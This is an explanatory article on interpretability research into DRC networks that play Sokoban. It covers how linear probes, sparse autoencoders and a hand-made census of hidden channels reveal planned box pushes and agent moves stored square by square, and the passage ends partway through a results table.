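# Path channels in DRC Sokoban agents: how planned box pushes and agent moves are stored square by square

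## Sokoban, the DRC network and its hidden channels

A Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, is a small neural network that plays puzzle games. Guez, Mirza and colleagues at DeepMind described the design in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019) and trained it on several games, including the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They used model-free reinforcement learning, in which the network plays, receives rewards and penalties, and has its weights adjusted to favour moves that led to more reward. The network has no built-in simulator of the game and no search program to try out moves, but it plays well, and the way it plays led its designers to argue that it plans.

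Later researchers found the plan stored in a simple form in the network's memory, which consists of sheets of numbers, each with the shape of the board. Some sheets are active on the squares from which the agent will later push a box in a particular direction. Others are active on the squares that the agent itself will later leave in a particular direction. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) named both kinds of sheet path channels in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. The rules of the game and the way the network's memory comes to resemble a board help explain why a plan might take this form.

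### The game and its levels

Sokoban takes place on a grid of walls and floor. Some floor squares hold boxes and some are targets. The agent moves one square up, down, left or right. If it steps into a square that holds a box, it pushes the box one square in the same direction, unless a wall or another box is in the way. It cannot pull boxes, so to move a box to the right it must first get to the box's left side. The agent wins when every box is on a target.

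This is why a push can be irreversible. To get a box out of a corner, the agent would have to stand where the wall is. A box against a long straight wall can slide along it but never leave it, so if there is no target along that wall, the level is lost, even if the agent still has dozens of legal moves. Players call such positions deadlocks. *Sokoban* (1999), a set of conference slides, compares the game with the 15-puzzle and Rubik's Cube, where a player can undo any move. It estimates about 10^98 positions for Sokoban and 10^19 for the cube, but the Sokoban figure is for puzzles with solutions of 97 to 674 moves, which are much bigger than the levels discussed below. Joseph Culberson showed in 1997 that Sokoban in general is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory.

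The levels for nearly all the DRC work come from Boxoban, a collection that DeepMind released with the 2019 paper. Each is a 10×10 grid with four boxes and four targets. The outer ring is always wall, which leaves 8×8 squares to play on. There are three sets:

- *Unfiltered*: 900,000 training levels and 100,000 test levels, straight from a random level generator.
- *Medium*: 450,000 training levels and 50,000 test levels. Guez and colleagues trained a one-layer DRC, wiped its memory at every move, and kept only freshly generated levels that it failed to solve in ten attempts.
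- *Hard*: 3,332 levels from a separate medium set, all of which defeated a stronger, three-layer DRC in ten attempts.

"Hard" therefore means hard for a DRC, which need not match what a person or a search program finds hard.

The agent earns 10 points for solving the level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target, and loses 1 for pushing a box off a target. It also loses 0.01 points per step in the 2019 paper and 0.1 in most later work, so quicker solutions score higher.

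### From the board to a move

A DRC(D,N) network has D layers and runs them all N times for each move. A *step* is one move, with one new observation of the board, and a *tick* is one pass through all the layers. The best-studied network, a DRC(3,3) from the research organisation FAR.AI, has three layers and makes three ticks per step.

At each step this network receives the board as a 10×10 colour image with one pixel per square. An *encoder* of two convolutions processes the image. A convolution computes each output square as a weighted sum of the input squares around it, using the same weights, called its *kernel*, everywhere on the board. The encoder's kernels cover 4×4 squares. The encoder outputs 32 grids of 10×10 numbers, called *channels*.

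The encoded board then goes to all three layers. Each is a ConvLSTM, a convolutional version of the long short-term memory unit, which is a recurrent unit with gates that control what enters and leaves its memory. Each layer carries a *cell state* c and a *hidden state* h from one tick to the next, each with 32 channels. The layers update in order. Each takes in the encoded board, the hidden state of the layer below, and its own hidden state from the previous tick. The first layer has no layer below it, so it receives the last layer's hidden state from the previous tick instead. Because of this feedback, three ticks give the network nine layers of computation in sequence before it moves.

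The kernels inside these layers cover only 3×3 squares, so information travels one square per layer. A faster route, *pool-and-inject*, takes each channel's mean and maximum over the whole board, combines them with learned weights, and feeds the result to every square at the next tick. An extra input channel has ones along the border and zeros elsewhere, because convolutions cannot otherwise distinguish the edge of the board from the middle. In tests by Guez and colleagues, the network without pool-and-inject learned more slowly at first but ended up equally good. Without the feedback from the last layer to the first, results varied more between runs and were slightly worse.

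After the third tick, the output network flattens the last layer's hidden state into 3,200 numbers and passes them through 256 hidden units. It outputs a probability for each of the four moves and an estimate of the reward still to come, which training uses as a baseline. The output network contains about 0.8 million of the 1.29 million parameters, and the rest are in the encoder and the recurrent layers. The next step's first tick starts from the recurrent layers' existing states, so a plan that the network forms at one step can survive to the next.

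### The gate equations

In each layer, four gates called i, j, f and o control the update at every tick. All four start from the same kind of weighted sum, z, each with weights of its own. Leaving out pool-and-inject and the border channel, and in lighter notation than the paper's, the update that Taufeeque and colleagues give for one layer at one tick is:

$$
\begin{aligned}
z_q &= A_q * e + B_q * u + R_q * h' + b_q \qquad \text{for each gate } q \text{ among } i, j, f, o\\
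i &= \tanh(z_i), \quad j = \sigma(z_j), \quad f = \sigma(z_f), \quad o = \tanh(z_o)\\
c &= f \odot c' + i \odot j\\
h &= o \odot \tanh(c)
\end{aligned}
$$

Here e is the encoded board at the current step, and u is the hidden state of the layer below at the same tick. For the first layer, u is the last layer's hidden state from the previous tick. h′ and c′ are the layer's own hidden state and cell state from the previous tick. At the first tick of a step, the previous tick is the last tick of the step before. Each A, B and R is a learned kernel, and each b is a learned constant, or bias. The asterisk stands for convolution, and ⊙ multiplies two blocks number by number. The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and tanh into the range from −1 to 1.

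The proposed new content is i, which can be positive or negative, and j sets how much of it enters the cell state. The forget gate f sets how much of the old cell state remains. The output gate o turns the cell state into the hidden state that other layers receive. In an ordinary LSTM, o lies between 0 and 1 and can only scale the signal down. FAR.AI's network uses tanh for o, so o can also flip the sign. The letters also differ between papers. In the 2019 equations, i is the gate that lies between 0 and 1, and the proposed content has no letter.

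The network evidently carries most of its information from one step to the next in the hidden state h, even though the cell state is meant to serve as an LSTM's memory. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced parts of the network with their average values at the first tick of every step. Performance fell by 21% when they replaced the cell state and by under 3% when they replaced the forget gate, but the network solved no levels when they replaced i, j, o or h. They therefore concentrated their search for path channels on the 96 hidden channels, 32 in each of three layers. Each channel's name gives its layer, state and number, so L1H17 is channel 17 of the hidden state in layer 1, counting layers from 0.

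### Why a state cell belongs to a board square

Every operation in the recurrent layers preserves the 10×10 layout. The convolutions take input from a small neighbourhood and write the result to the corresponding square, and the gates multiply numbers at the same square. The 32 numbers at row 4, column 7 of a layer therefore depend mostly on that square of the board and those around it, and the same rule produces the numbers at every square. The easiest place for the network to store "the box on this square goes right" would be at that same square in the layer.

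A channel need not line up exactly with the board, since a convolution can just as easily place its output a square or two to one side. In FAR.AI's network, many channels are slightly offset from the board. Taufeeque and colleagues estimated each channel's offset by shifting the board's features up to two squares in each direction and keeping the shift that best predicted the channel's activity. They correct for this offset before drawing any channel over a level.

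### Why Guez and colleagues inferred planning

Guez and colleagues argued for judging whether a network plans by its behaviour. A planner should cope with a huge variety of new situations, learn from relatively little data, and do better when it has more time to compute. Many textbook definitions also require a planner to use a model of its world to simulate the results of its actions. Guez and colleagues thought this too narrow, because it could exclude a network that had learned to imitate such a planner almost perfectly.

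DRC(3,3) solved 99% of the unfiltered test levels after a billion training steps. A large ResNet, a deep convolutional network with no memory between moves, reached 96%. Networks with planning machinery built into their structure did worse. I2A, which rolls out imagined futures with a learned model, solved 84%, although its inventors had earlier reported 90% under somewhat different conditions. The tree-shaped ATreeC solved 57%. DRC(3,3) also performed well on levels with more boxes than it was trained on. When the number of boxes rose from four to seven, its solve rate fell by 3.5 percentage points, compared with 18.5 for DRC(1,1).

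In a test of data efficiency with only 10,000 training levels, DRC(3,3) did 6.5 points worse on new levels than on its training levels. The gap was 33.5 points for the smaller DRC(1,1), even though the larger network would normally be expected to overfit more.

The test most relevant to later work gave trained networks extra thinking time. At the start of a level, the researchers fed them the same observation for up to ten steps, called *thinking steps*, during which their chosen moves had no effect. The DRC networks then solved about 5% more of the medium levels, while an LSTM without convolutions showed no such gain. Since the networks received no new information during those steps, the improvement has to come from further computation on the stored state.

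That is good evidence that the network computes something useful over time, but it doesn't show what the network computes. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, point out that mechanisms other than internal planning might produce the same behaviour in these games. The DRC also did not beat search outright. On the hard set, the larger DRC(9,1) solved 80% of levels in under 48 minutes of evaluation, while a tree search guided by a small DRC solved 94% in ten hours.

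### Two trained agents

Two groups have since trained DRC(3,3) networks and studied their internals. Adrià Garriga-Alonso of FAR.AI is an author on papers from both groups, but the networks are separate, and their differences are easy to lose track of.

| | Bush and colleagues' agent | FAR.AI's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 8×8 squares, seven symbolic values each | 10×10 RGB image, one pixel per square |
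| Size of each channel | 8×8 | 10×10 |
| Training levels | Boxoban unfiltered | Boxoban unfiltered |
| Length of training | 250 million transitions | 2 billion steps |
| Layers, ticks, channels per layer | 3, 3, 32 | 3, 3, 32 |

A transition is one step of play, so FAR.AI's network trained about eight times as long. A finding that holds in both networks holds across two input formats and two training lengths, but only for one architecture and one set of training levels. The path channels come from FAR.AI's network, whose weights are public. Its model card, *Trained learned planners*, lists 1,285,125 parameters, while the 2019 paper gives about 2 million for DRC(3,3). FAR.AI's researchers asked its authors about the mismatch and learned that the two networks are comparable in size and that some of the printed counts were typos.

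*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that FAR.AI's DRC agent solves 99.3% of the unfiltered test levels. That leaves almost no room for improvement, so the harder sets are more informative. With no thinking steps, the agent solves 76.6% of the medium validation levels and 42.8% of the hard ones. Six thinking steps at the start raise these figures to 81.3% and 49.7%. (Guez and colleagues reached above 90% on medium levels, but their networks had trained on medium levels.) FAR.AI also trained a ResNet for comparison, with 3.07 million parameters, more than twice as many as the DRC. It solves 97.9% of the unfiltered levels but only 59.4% of the medium ones. Recurrence seems to help on levels that require planning ahead, although the two networks differ in more than recurrence.

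The gain from thinking steps appeared within the first 70 million steps of training. It then grew on hard levels and shrank on medium ones, perhaps because the network had learned to solve more of the medium levels without the extra thinking steps.

Judging by the order of events, extra thinking time seems to keep the agent from placing boxes too soon. The blog post *Pacing Outside the Box* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) examines the levels that the agent solves with six thinking steps but not with none. On these levels, thinking makes the agent slower to place the first three boxes and quicker to place the fourth. Without the extra time, it tends to push a box onto its target early and block the way for the others. The Alignment Forum version of the post adds that this is not necessarily a mistake, since every step carries a penalty and the agent can earn more reward by solving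 somewhat fewer levels faster. Beyond about six thinking steps, the solve rate levels off or dips slightly. The plan that researchers can decode from the network also grows during the thinking steps.

### Reading a network's state: probes, F1 and AUC

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activations while leaving the network unchanged. For each possible answer *k*, such as "a box will leave this square to the left", it computes a score l_k = w_k · g, where g is the list of activations and w_k is a list of learned weights, and it picks the answer with the highest score. Because a probe is so simple, its success suggests that the activations already contained the information in a readily usable form. Probes do recover future moves from DRC networks, but they cannot show that the network uses this information. As Taufeeque and colleagues stress in the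 2024 paper, showing that requires changing the activations and checking whether behaviour changes to match.

*F1* measures how well a classifier identifies one class at a time. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of squares the probe marked "left" that really were "left") and recall (the share of true "left" squares that the probe found). It runs from 0 to 1, though papers often print it as a percentage. FAR.AI scores each class against the rest in this way.

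*Macro F1* is the plain average of the F1 scores over all classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Bush and colleagues use it because on most squares of most boards the right answer is "never", meaning that no box will leave that square again. Suppose that boxes will leave 10 of 64 squares, and that each of the four directions occurs at least once. A probe that answers "never" everywhere is right on 84% of squares, but its macro F1 is about 0.18 because it scores zero on every direction.

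*AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, suits a single channel because the channel gives each square a number rather than a yes-or-no prediction, and AUC doesn't require choosing a cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen square where the move happens has a higher activation than a randomly chosen square where it doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

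## Linear probes that read future moves from each square

To train a probe, Bush and colleagues first had to guess how the network might represent a plan. A move in Sokoban changes only the squares next to the agent, so they guessed that the network would store facts about single squares rather than about the whole board. They picked two such facts, one about the agent and one about the boxes.

### Two labels for every square

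*Agent Approach Direction* is the direction in which the agent will be moving the next time it steps onto a square. *Box Push Direction* is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square. Both labels have five classes: up, down, left, right and never. "Never" means that the event will not happen again before the episode ends. (The paper sometimes words the approach label as the side the agent comes from, which would swap left and right. It also states that the classes are the agent's movement directions, and that is the reading used here.)

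Suppose three boxes are already on targets and the fourth is at row 2, column 2, counting rows from the top. Its target is at row 4, column 4. The agent stands directly above the box and moves down, down, left, down, right, right. The first two moves push the box down to row 4, the next two take the agent round to the box's left side, and the last two push the box onto the target. The table gives each label before and after the first push. Its last column shows an alternative label that Bush and colleagues tested, *Agent Exit Direction*, which is the direction in which the agent will next leave the square.

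| Square (row, column) | Box Push Direction | Agent Approach Direction | Agent Exit Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), agent's start | never → never | never → never | down → never |
| (2, 2), box's start | down → never | down → never | down → down |
| (3, 2) | down → down | down → down | left → left |
| (3, 1) | never → never | left → left | down → down |
| (4, 1) | never → never | down → down | right → right |
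| (4, 2) | right → right | right → right | right → right |
| (4, 3) | right → right | right → right | never → never |
| (4, 4), target | never → never | never → never | never → never |
| all other squares | never → never | never → never | never → never |

The first push changes the box and approach labels only on the square the box has just left. Each label describes only the next event on its square, so if the agent were later going to push a second box to the right across (3, 2), the label there would stay "down" until the first box had left and then become "right".

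The box and approach labels agree on all four squares that the box leaves, because the agent pushes a box off a square by stepping onto that square in the same direction. They differ on (3, 1) and (4, 1), where the agent is only walking.

Such a table can be completed only after the episode ends, because its labels record what this particular agent went on to do, whether or not its moves were good. If the agent gets stuck, its useless moves also become labels. If the network holds one plan now and follows another later, the probe's score falls even when it reads the first plan correctly.

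The labels also leave out part of a full plan when several boxes still have to move, because a map of pushes gives the routes but not the order. Taufeeque and colleagues point out this gap in their 2024 paper on FAR.AI's network. They trained a separate probe to predict which box the agent would move next.

### Bush and colleagues' probes and their scores

Bush and colleagues trained separate probes for each of the three layers to read its cell state after the last tick of a step. A 1×1 probe takes the 32 numbers at one square and has a weight for each combination of number and class, 160 in total. A 3×3 probe also takes the numbers at the eight surrounding squares, so it has 1,440 weights. Each probe applies the same weights at every square, so it can't learn, for example, that agents rarely visit the top left corner.

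The training data came from 3,000 episodes on unfiltered training levels (about 106,600 steps), and the test data came from 1,000 episodes on unfiltered validation levels (about 25,700 steps). The researchers trained five copies of each probe from different random starting weights. As a baseline, they trained probes of the same two sizes on the raw observation, which records only what each square holds, such as a wall or a box on a target.

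The paper lists an F1 score for every class. Averaging the five classes gives these macro F1 scores:

| Label and probe | First layer | Second layer | Third layer | Raw observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent approach, 1×1 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Agent approach, 3×3 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box push, 1×1 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Box push, 3×3 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

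The five copies of each cell-state probe gave almost identical results. "Never" is easier to predict than the directions, with an F1 above 0.97 everywhere in the cell state. The 1×1 box probe on the second layer scores between 0.91 and 0.93 on each direction. Probes can read both labels from all three layers, so Bush and colleagues suspect that the network refines one plan as it passes through the layers.

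The 1×1 baseline is very weak because it receives only the type of one square, so it must make the same prediction for every square of that type. It scores zero on up, down and left for both labels. It appears to predict "right" wherever there is a box off its target and "never" elsewhere. Its precision of 0.27 on "right" for both labels is consistent with this, because the agent can enter a box's square only by pushing the box off, so the two labels always match there.

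Bush and colleagues also ran the 1×1 probes over whole boards and drew the predicted directions as arrows. The arrows mostly joined up into paths for the agent and routes from particular boxes to particular targets. A 1×1 probe classifies each square from that square's activations alone, so the joined-up routes must come from the network.

In these drawings, the box routes contained far fewer mistakes than the agent's paths, and the mistakes in the agent's paths tended to be where it was walking rather than pushing. Bush and colleagues take this as a sign that the network mainly plans the boxes' routes and then adds the agent's walk where necessary. The scores also support this, but the drawings are weaker evidence than they appear because the researchers chose moments when at least one layer held a complete and correct plan.

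### Why the 3×3 result places the information on the square

The cell state at a square already holds most of the information about that square's future that a probe could get from the surrounding squares. Widening the probe from 1×1 to 3×3 raises macro F1 on the cell state by between 0.01 and 0.08. The gain would be much larger if the network spread this information over the surrounding cells. On the raw observation, the wider probe gains 0.24 for the agent and 0.27 for boxes, so the surrounding squares do help predict what will happen. Probes on 5×5 and 7×7 patches gave similar results.

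The gain is not negligible in the first layer, where the wider patch raises the agent score from 0.80 to 0.88, closing about two fifths of the gap to a perfect score. Continuous routes would produce some gain even if the network stored every square's label exactly at that square. If the square above is marked "down", the agent or a box will probably arrive at this square next. A channel that is offset by one square would also favour the 3×3 probe. FAR.AI's network has such channels, though that doesn't prove that Bush and colleagues' network does.

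### Labels that fit less well

A probe can succeed on a label that only roughly matches what the network stores, so Bush and colleagues tried several other labels. They first dropped the directions, so that the probes predicted only whether the agent would enter a square again or push a box off it again. If the network stored just a set of squares to visit, the probes should score much higher on this simpler label. The scores rose only slightly, which suggests that the network also stores directions. The small rise could come from squares that the plan includes before their direction is settled.

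Bush and colleagues then tested labels that swapped entering and leaving. *Agent Exit Direction*, the direction in which the agent leaves a square, did moderately worse than Agent Approach Direction with 1×1 probes. *Box Approach Direction*, the direction in which the next box will arrive on a square, did slightly worse than Box Push Direction. They had expected this because the agent pushes a box off a square by moving onto it, and the original labels record the agent entering and the box leaving.

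The last alternative was that the network stores its plan as a list of the actions it will take in one step, two steps, and so on up to ten. For each delay, Bush and colleagues trained a probe on a whole layer's cell state at once, with 10,240 weights, 64 times as many as a 1×1 probe. These probes beat the raw-observation baseline only slightly, so the researchers conclude that the network does not plan by storing a sequence of timed actions. The result shows only that no such list is available to a linear probe, but it fits well with a plan that the network lays out on the board. A map of arrows shows where the agent will turn left but not when it will get there, and when several planned paths start near the agent, it doesn't show which one comes first.

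### FAR.AI's probes

Taufeeque and colleagues adapted this square-by-square design for FAR.AI's network. Their main probes read both the hidden state and the cell state in all three layers, which gives 64 numbers per layer and 192 in total for each square. A single probe can therefore combine information from different layers, which Bush and colleagues' single-layer probes could not do. Taufeeque and colleagues trained their probes with an L1 penalty, which pushes unhelpful weights towards zero.

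The training data came from the hard levels and excluded the first five steps of each episode because the plan is still forming then. The test data came from the first 1,000 medium validation levels. The box probe reached an F1 of 86.4% and the agent probe 72.3%.

These figures are not directly comparable with the macro F1 scores above. FAR.AI used harder levels and a different network, and it pooled the yes-or-no decisions for the separate classes to compute a single F1. The pool presumably leaves out "no visit", FAR.AI's name for "never". If that class were included, pooled F1 would equal accuracy, and a box probe that answered "no visit" for every square would probably beat 86.4%. But both teams' probes read box moves more accurately than agent moves.

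The box probe also predicted at least 90% of the box moves that the agent eventually made when they were still 50 steps away. Only long episodes contain such distant moves, since the median solution of an unfiltered training level is 30 steps long. The 90% figure covers only moves that happened, so unlike the F1 score, it doesn't penalise the probe for predicting pushes that never came.

The two teams' box labels are essentially the same, but their agent labels differ. FAR.AI labels a square with the direction the agent takes when it leaves the square on its next visit, while Bush and colleagues use the direction in which it moves onto the square. In the example above, the agent enters (3, 2) moving down and leaves it moving left, so FAR.AI's label is "left" and Bush and colleagues' is "down". The labels differ in this way at every square where the agent turns.

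This may explain part of FAR.AI's lower agent score, since Bush and colleagues found the leaving label harder to read in their own network. But the two labels are closely related. When the agent moves down one square, the leaving label marks the upper square as "down" and the entering label marks the lower square as "down". A channel for downward moves that fits one label will therefore fit the other after a shift of one square, at least where the path doesn't cross itself. Convolutions can easily shift a pattern, so a preference for one label may depend more on where a network places its marks than on what it plans.

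### What the baseline rules out

The raw-observation baseline tests whether the probes could compute future moves themselves, in which case their scores would be weak evidence about the network. Linear probes of these sizes clearly can't do that from the board, so the network must have done most of the computation.

A probe may also score well by memorising its training labels. John Hewitt and Percy Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) measures this in language models by giving every word a random label and training a probe on those labels. A linear probe that identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy also got 71.2% on the random labels, which it could only have memorised. The Sokoban probes have much less capacity to memorise. A 1×1 probe has 160 weights for the roughly 6.8 million labelled squares in its training data, and the researchers test it on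 levels it has not seen.

The baseline is less useful for deciding whether the network plans, because a 1×1 baseline gets only one square of the board. The cell state at that square has passed through many convolutions and the pool-and-inject route, so it can draw on the whole board. For example, a channel might mark every square with a box on it and a target further along the same row. This would be a rule of thumb, not a plan, but it would help a probe predict pushes and beat the baseline. Simple rules like this seem unlikely to produce the long, winding routes that the probes decode, but the baseline alone does not rule out more elaborate rules.

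The game is deterministic and the trained agent always takes the move with the highest score, so the opening board and the network's weights together determine every later label. A sufficiently powerful classifier could therefore learn to predict the labels from the board by reproducing what the network does. In this sense, the network adds no information. The linear probe detects that the network has turned information implicit in the position into numbers from which a weighted sum can recover the next push.

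*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes another control, which is to probe a randomised version of the network. Such probes can do surprisingly well because even random features preserve much of the input. Bush and colleagues ran a similar test by training new probes on copies of the network saved every million transitions early in training. The scores rose over the first 50 million transitions but were still somewhat below the finished network's at that point. So training creates most of the signal that the probes read. The comparison is imperfect, though, because an agent that has barely begun to learn also acts more erratically, so its future behaviour would be harder to predict from any set of numbers.

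### Information that a network holds but may not use

A probe's score is calculated without the network's output, so no baseline can show that the network uses the information the probe finds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, makes the same point.

Experiments support this concern. Belinkov reviews a study in which Yanai Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as parts of speech from a language model's activations. Removing some properties that probes could read very well had little effect on the model's predictions. Belinkov also reviews work he co-wrote, in which probes could predict a property even from models whose training task did not require it.

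This could happen in Sokoban because the network's estimate of the reward still to come depends heavily on how many steps remain. A map of the squares the agent will visit would be very useful for that estimate, even if the network chose its moves by some other means.

Taufeeque and colleagues found evidence that such a map could serve this purpose. They trained a probe to predict the reward estimate from each channel's average over the board, and it explained between 95.2% and 99.5% of the variance, depending on the layer. They attribute this to the probe indirectly counting the squares on which the agent will step. Predictive scores are therefore not enough to establish whether a plan guides the agent or only helps to forecast its reward. To test this, both teams altered the activations with vectors taken from their probes.

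The same result also illustrates how a probe can succeed by adding up signals that merely correlate with its target, even if no single quantity in the network corresponds to the answer. When Taufeeque and colleagues trained probes to predict the reward estimate from single squares, the variance explained fell to between 41.0% and 79.2%, and they found no sign that these probes were reading the values of different plans.

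A small calculation shows why this is hard to avoid. Say that two channels both follow a planned push s, each with its own random noise:

$$
a = s + \varepsilon_1, \qquad b = s + \varepsilon_2
$$

If the two noises are independent and equally large, the average (a + b)/2 has half the noise variance of either channel. A probe trained to predict s will therefore give a and b equal weight, even if the rest of the network reads only a, so that b has no effect on the agent's moves. An L1 penalty doesn't fix this, because it drops channels that predict s poorly, whether or not the network uses them.

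Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) conclude that the earlier Sokoban probes gave weight to the path channels, but also to channels whose activity was only correlated with the agent's plans.

A probe can also test only for what its designers thought to look for, as Belinkov points out. If two boxes will leave the same square in different directions at different times, both teams' labels record only the first push. Even a perfect score would not show whether the network had already stored the second push.

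## From probes to single channels

A trained probe adds up many channels, so it can't show which ones the rest of the network uses. One way to avoid this problem is to examine the channels one at a time, without training a probe. FAR.AI's researchers came to this approach after trying a sparse autoencoder, another trained tool.

### A sparse autoencoder and four raw channels

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns, without labels, to express a list of activations as a sum of a few patterns from a dictionary. Researchers mostly use it on language models, where a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. This happens because a network can represent more concepts than it has units by giving each concept its own mixture of units. Researchers hope that each pattern in the dictionary, called a *feature*, has just one meaning.

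In the October 2024 version of their first paper on the network, Taufeeque and colleagues trained autoencoders on the hidden state at single squares. The input h is the list of 32 numbers at one square. In simplified notation, their type of autoencoder computes

$$
a = \mathrm{TopK}(W h + b), \qquad \hat h = D a + d
$$

W and b produce a score for every feature. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and D and d rebuild the 32 numbers from the remaining scores. Training adjusts the weights to bring ĥ as close to h as possible. Since the same autoencoder runs on every square, each feature gives a 10×10 map, as a channel does.

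The researchers trained a separate autoencoder for each layer, tried various settings, and kept the autoencoders that explained more than 90% of the variance and whose maps they could interpret by eye. For the last layer, they give examples with k = 8, so at most eight features are active on a square.

Some of these features tracked the agent's next move. The researchers then saw the same information in four raw channels of the last layer: L3C29, L3C8, L3C27 and L3C3. Those names count layers from 1. In the 2025 numbering, which starts at 0, the channels are L2H29, L2H8, L2H27 and L2H3. They stand for up, down, left and right, in that order. Each is active over the whole board when the agent is about to move in its direction.

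A raw channel, an autoencoder feature and a probe each turn a square's activations into one number, so F1 can score all three against the same next-action label. For the move "up", that label is 1 on every square if the agent moves up next and 0 on every square otherwise. The probe has the advantage because training fits its weights to the label. The autoencoder is trained without the label, and a raw channel has only a cut-off to fit. But according to the 2025 analysis, the next-action channels already reach an AUC of about 1 for the agent's next move, which leaves little for the probe or the autoencoder to add.

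*Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the path-channel paper, lists four methods that worked poorly on this network: sparse autoencoders, network pruning, automated circuit discovery and writing out the network's causal graph as code.

Single channels may be so readable because the network's gates squash and multiply each channel separately. A concept stored in one channel passes through the gates intact, while a concept spread over several channels may not. The encoder, however, has no nonlinearity between its two convolutions, so the network could mix the channels between them in any invertible way and undo the mixing in the second convolution without changing the output. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore don't interpret the encoder's channels individually.

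### A census of 96 channels

For the 2025 work, Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 hidden channels by hand. They watched a channel while the agent played, guessed its purpose, and tested the guess on further data or by altering the channel. When the hidden state alone was hard to interpret, they also looked at the cell state and the four gates used to compute it.

They sorted the channels into seven groups. The counts by layer below come from their list of channel names.

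| Group | What the channels mark | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box-movement | Squares that a box will leave in one given direction | 9 | 7 | 4 | 20 |
| Agent-movement | Squares that the agent will leave in one given direction | 2 | 5 | 3 | 10 |
| Combined path | Planned moves in two or more directions | 8 | 8 | 13 | 29 |
| Grid-next-action (GNA) | The next move, on the agent's square | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
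| Pooled-next-action (PNA) | The next move, on all squares | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Entity | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| No label | Unclear | 11 | 8 | 2 | 21 |
| All channels | | 32 | 32 | 32 | 96 |

The first three groups are the 59 path channels (20 + 10 + 29), and the other four are the 37 non-path channels (4 + 4 + 8 + 21). The GNA and PNA channels concern the agent's moves but count as non-path because they hold only the next move. The three layers have 19, 20 and 20 path channels, so no single layer holds the plan. This fits the finding that probes could read future moves from all three layers of Bush and colleagues' network.

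The channels are split less evenly by direction. Of the box-movement channels, three are for up, six for down, five for left and six for right. Of the agent-movement channels, three are for up, two for down, one for left and four for right. Sokoban's rules treat up and down the same, so these counts probably reflect accidents of training. Where a direction has several channels, some represent pushes in the near future and others represent more distant ones, so the channels are not purely duplicates.

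Of the 59 path channels, 30 each represent a single direction of travel. Nearly half are combined channels, and some of these are strange. L1H4, for example, is positive where a box will go left and negative where a box will go right.

### Displaced channels

An offset channel is easy to misread. In the earlier example, the agent pushes a box down from (2, 2) to (4, 2) and then right to (4, 4). The box-down channel L1H17 lines up with the board, so ideally it would mark (2, 2) and (3, 2). The box-right channel L1H13 sits one row too high, so it would mark (3, 2) and (3, 3) instead of (4, 2) and (4, 3). Someone who laid both channels over the board without correcting for the offset would conclude that the network has planned both a down push and a right push from (3, 2), and none from (4, 2).

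To find each channel's displacement, Taufeeque and colleagues tried to predict the channel from things they already knew about the board and the rest of the episode. Five of their features describe each square at present:

- the agent is there
- it is floor
- it holds a box that is not on a target
- it holds a box that is on a target
- it is an empty target

Another 12 channels represent future moves, three for each direction. The first marks squares that a box will leave in that direction, and the second does the same for the agent. The third is active across the whole board if the agent's next move is in that direction.

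For channel m, the model is a linear regression with 17 weights and a constant:

$$
h_m(r+\Delta r,\; c+\Delta c) \;\approx\; \beta_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{17} \beta_k\, \varphi_k(r, c)
$$

Here φ_k(r, c) is feature k at row r and column c. The researchers fitted the regression for all 25 combinations of Δr and Δc from −2 to 2 and kept the one with the smallest error. For L1H13 the best shift is Δr = −1, Δc = 0, so the channel's activity appears one square above the square it concerns.

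Only 25 of the 96 channels need no shift. Of the other 71, all but two sit one square up, one square left, or both. The exceptions are L0H0, which sits one square down, and L1H5, an agent-up channel, which sits two up and one left. The encoder may cause this offset towards the top left. A 4×4 kernel has no middle square, so its output must sit half a square off centre, and the encoder applies two such kernels in a row.

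Taufeeque and colleagues checked all 96 shifts by eye and judged them correct. Their informal notes on the channels also give many displacements. Most match the regression, but about a dozen do not, possibly because the notes are older. For example, L1H13's displacement is one square left in the notes but one square up in the regression.

A shift along a channel's own direction is also hard to detect. If a box will move right across five squares and the channel is shifted one square to the left, it still marks four of the five squares correctly and is wrong only at the two ends. A sideways shift is much easier to detect because the channel then misses all five squares.

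### Negative channels

Many channels, including L1H17, mark a planned move with a strongly negative number. According to the notes, at least seven of the 20 box-movement channels do this. "Active" therefore has to mean far from zero, with whichever sign the channel uses.

The sign makes no difference to the layers that read the channel, because a negative kernel weight on a negative channel has the same effect as a positive weight on a positive one. Training therefore favors neither sign.

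The sign can also change when one channel copies another. The agent-down channel L1H18 gets part of its input from L1H17, through positive kernels into the gates i and o. Where L1H17 is strongly negative, both gates become negative. The negative i makes the cell state negative, and multiplying that by the negative o makes L1H18 positive.

A channel's sign matters because reversing it turns an AUC of A into 1 − A. A box-down channel that separates the squares almost perfectly but uses negative values would score close to 0, so selecting channels by highest AUC would miss it. The regression avoids this problem because its weights can be negative.

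### How well the labels predict the channels

The same regression also checks the labels. Unlike a probe, it predicts one channel at a time from known facts, so other channels cannot contribute to the prediction.

Taufeeque and colleagues measured the correlation between each channel's predicted and actual activations. They then repeated the regression with only the five present features, to see how much of the activity the current board could account for. These are the averages for each group:

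| Group | All 17 features | 5 present features |
|---|---|---|
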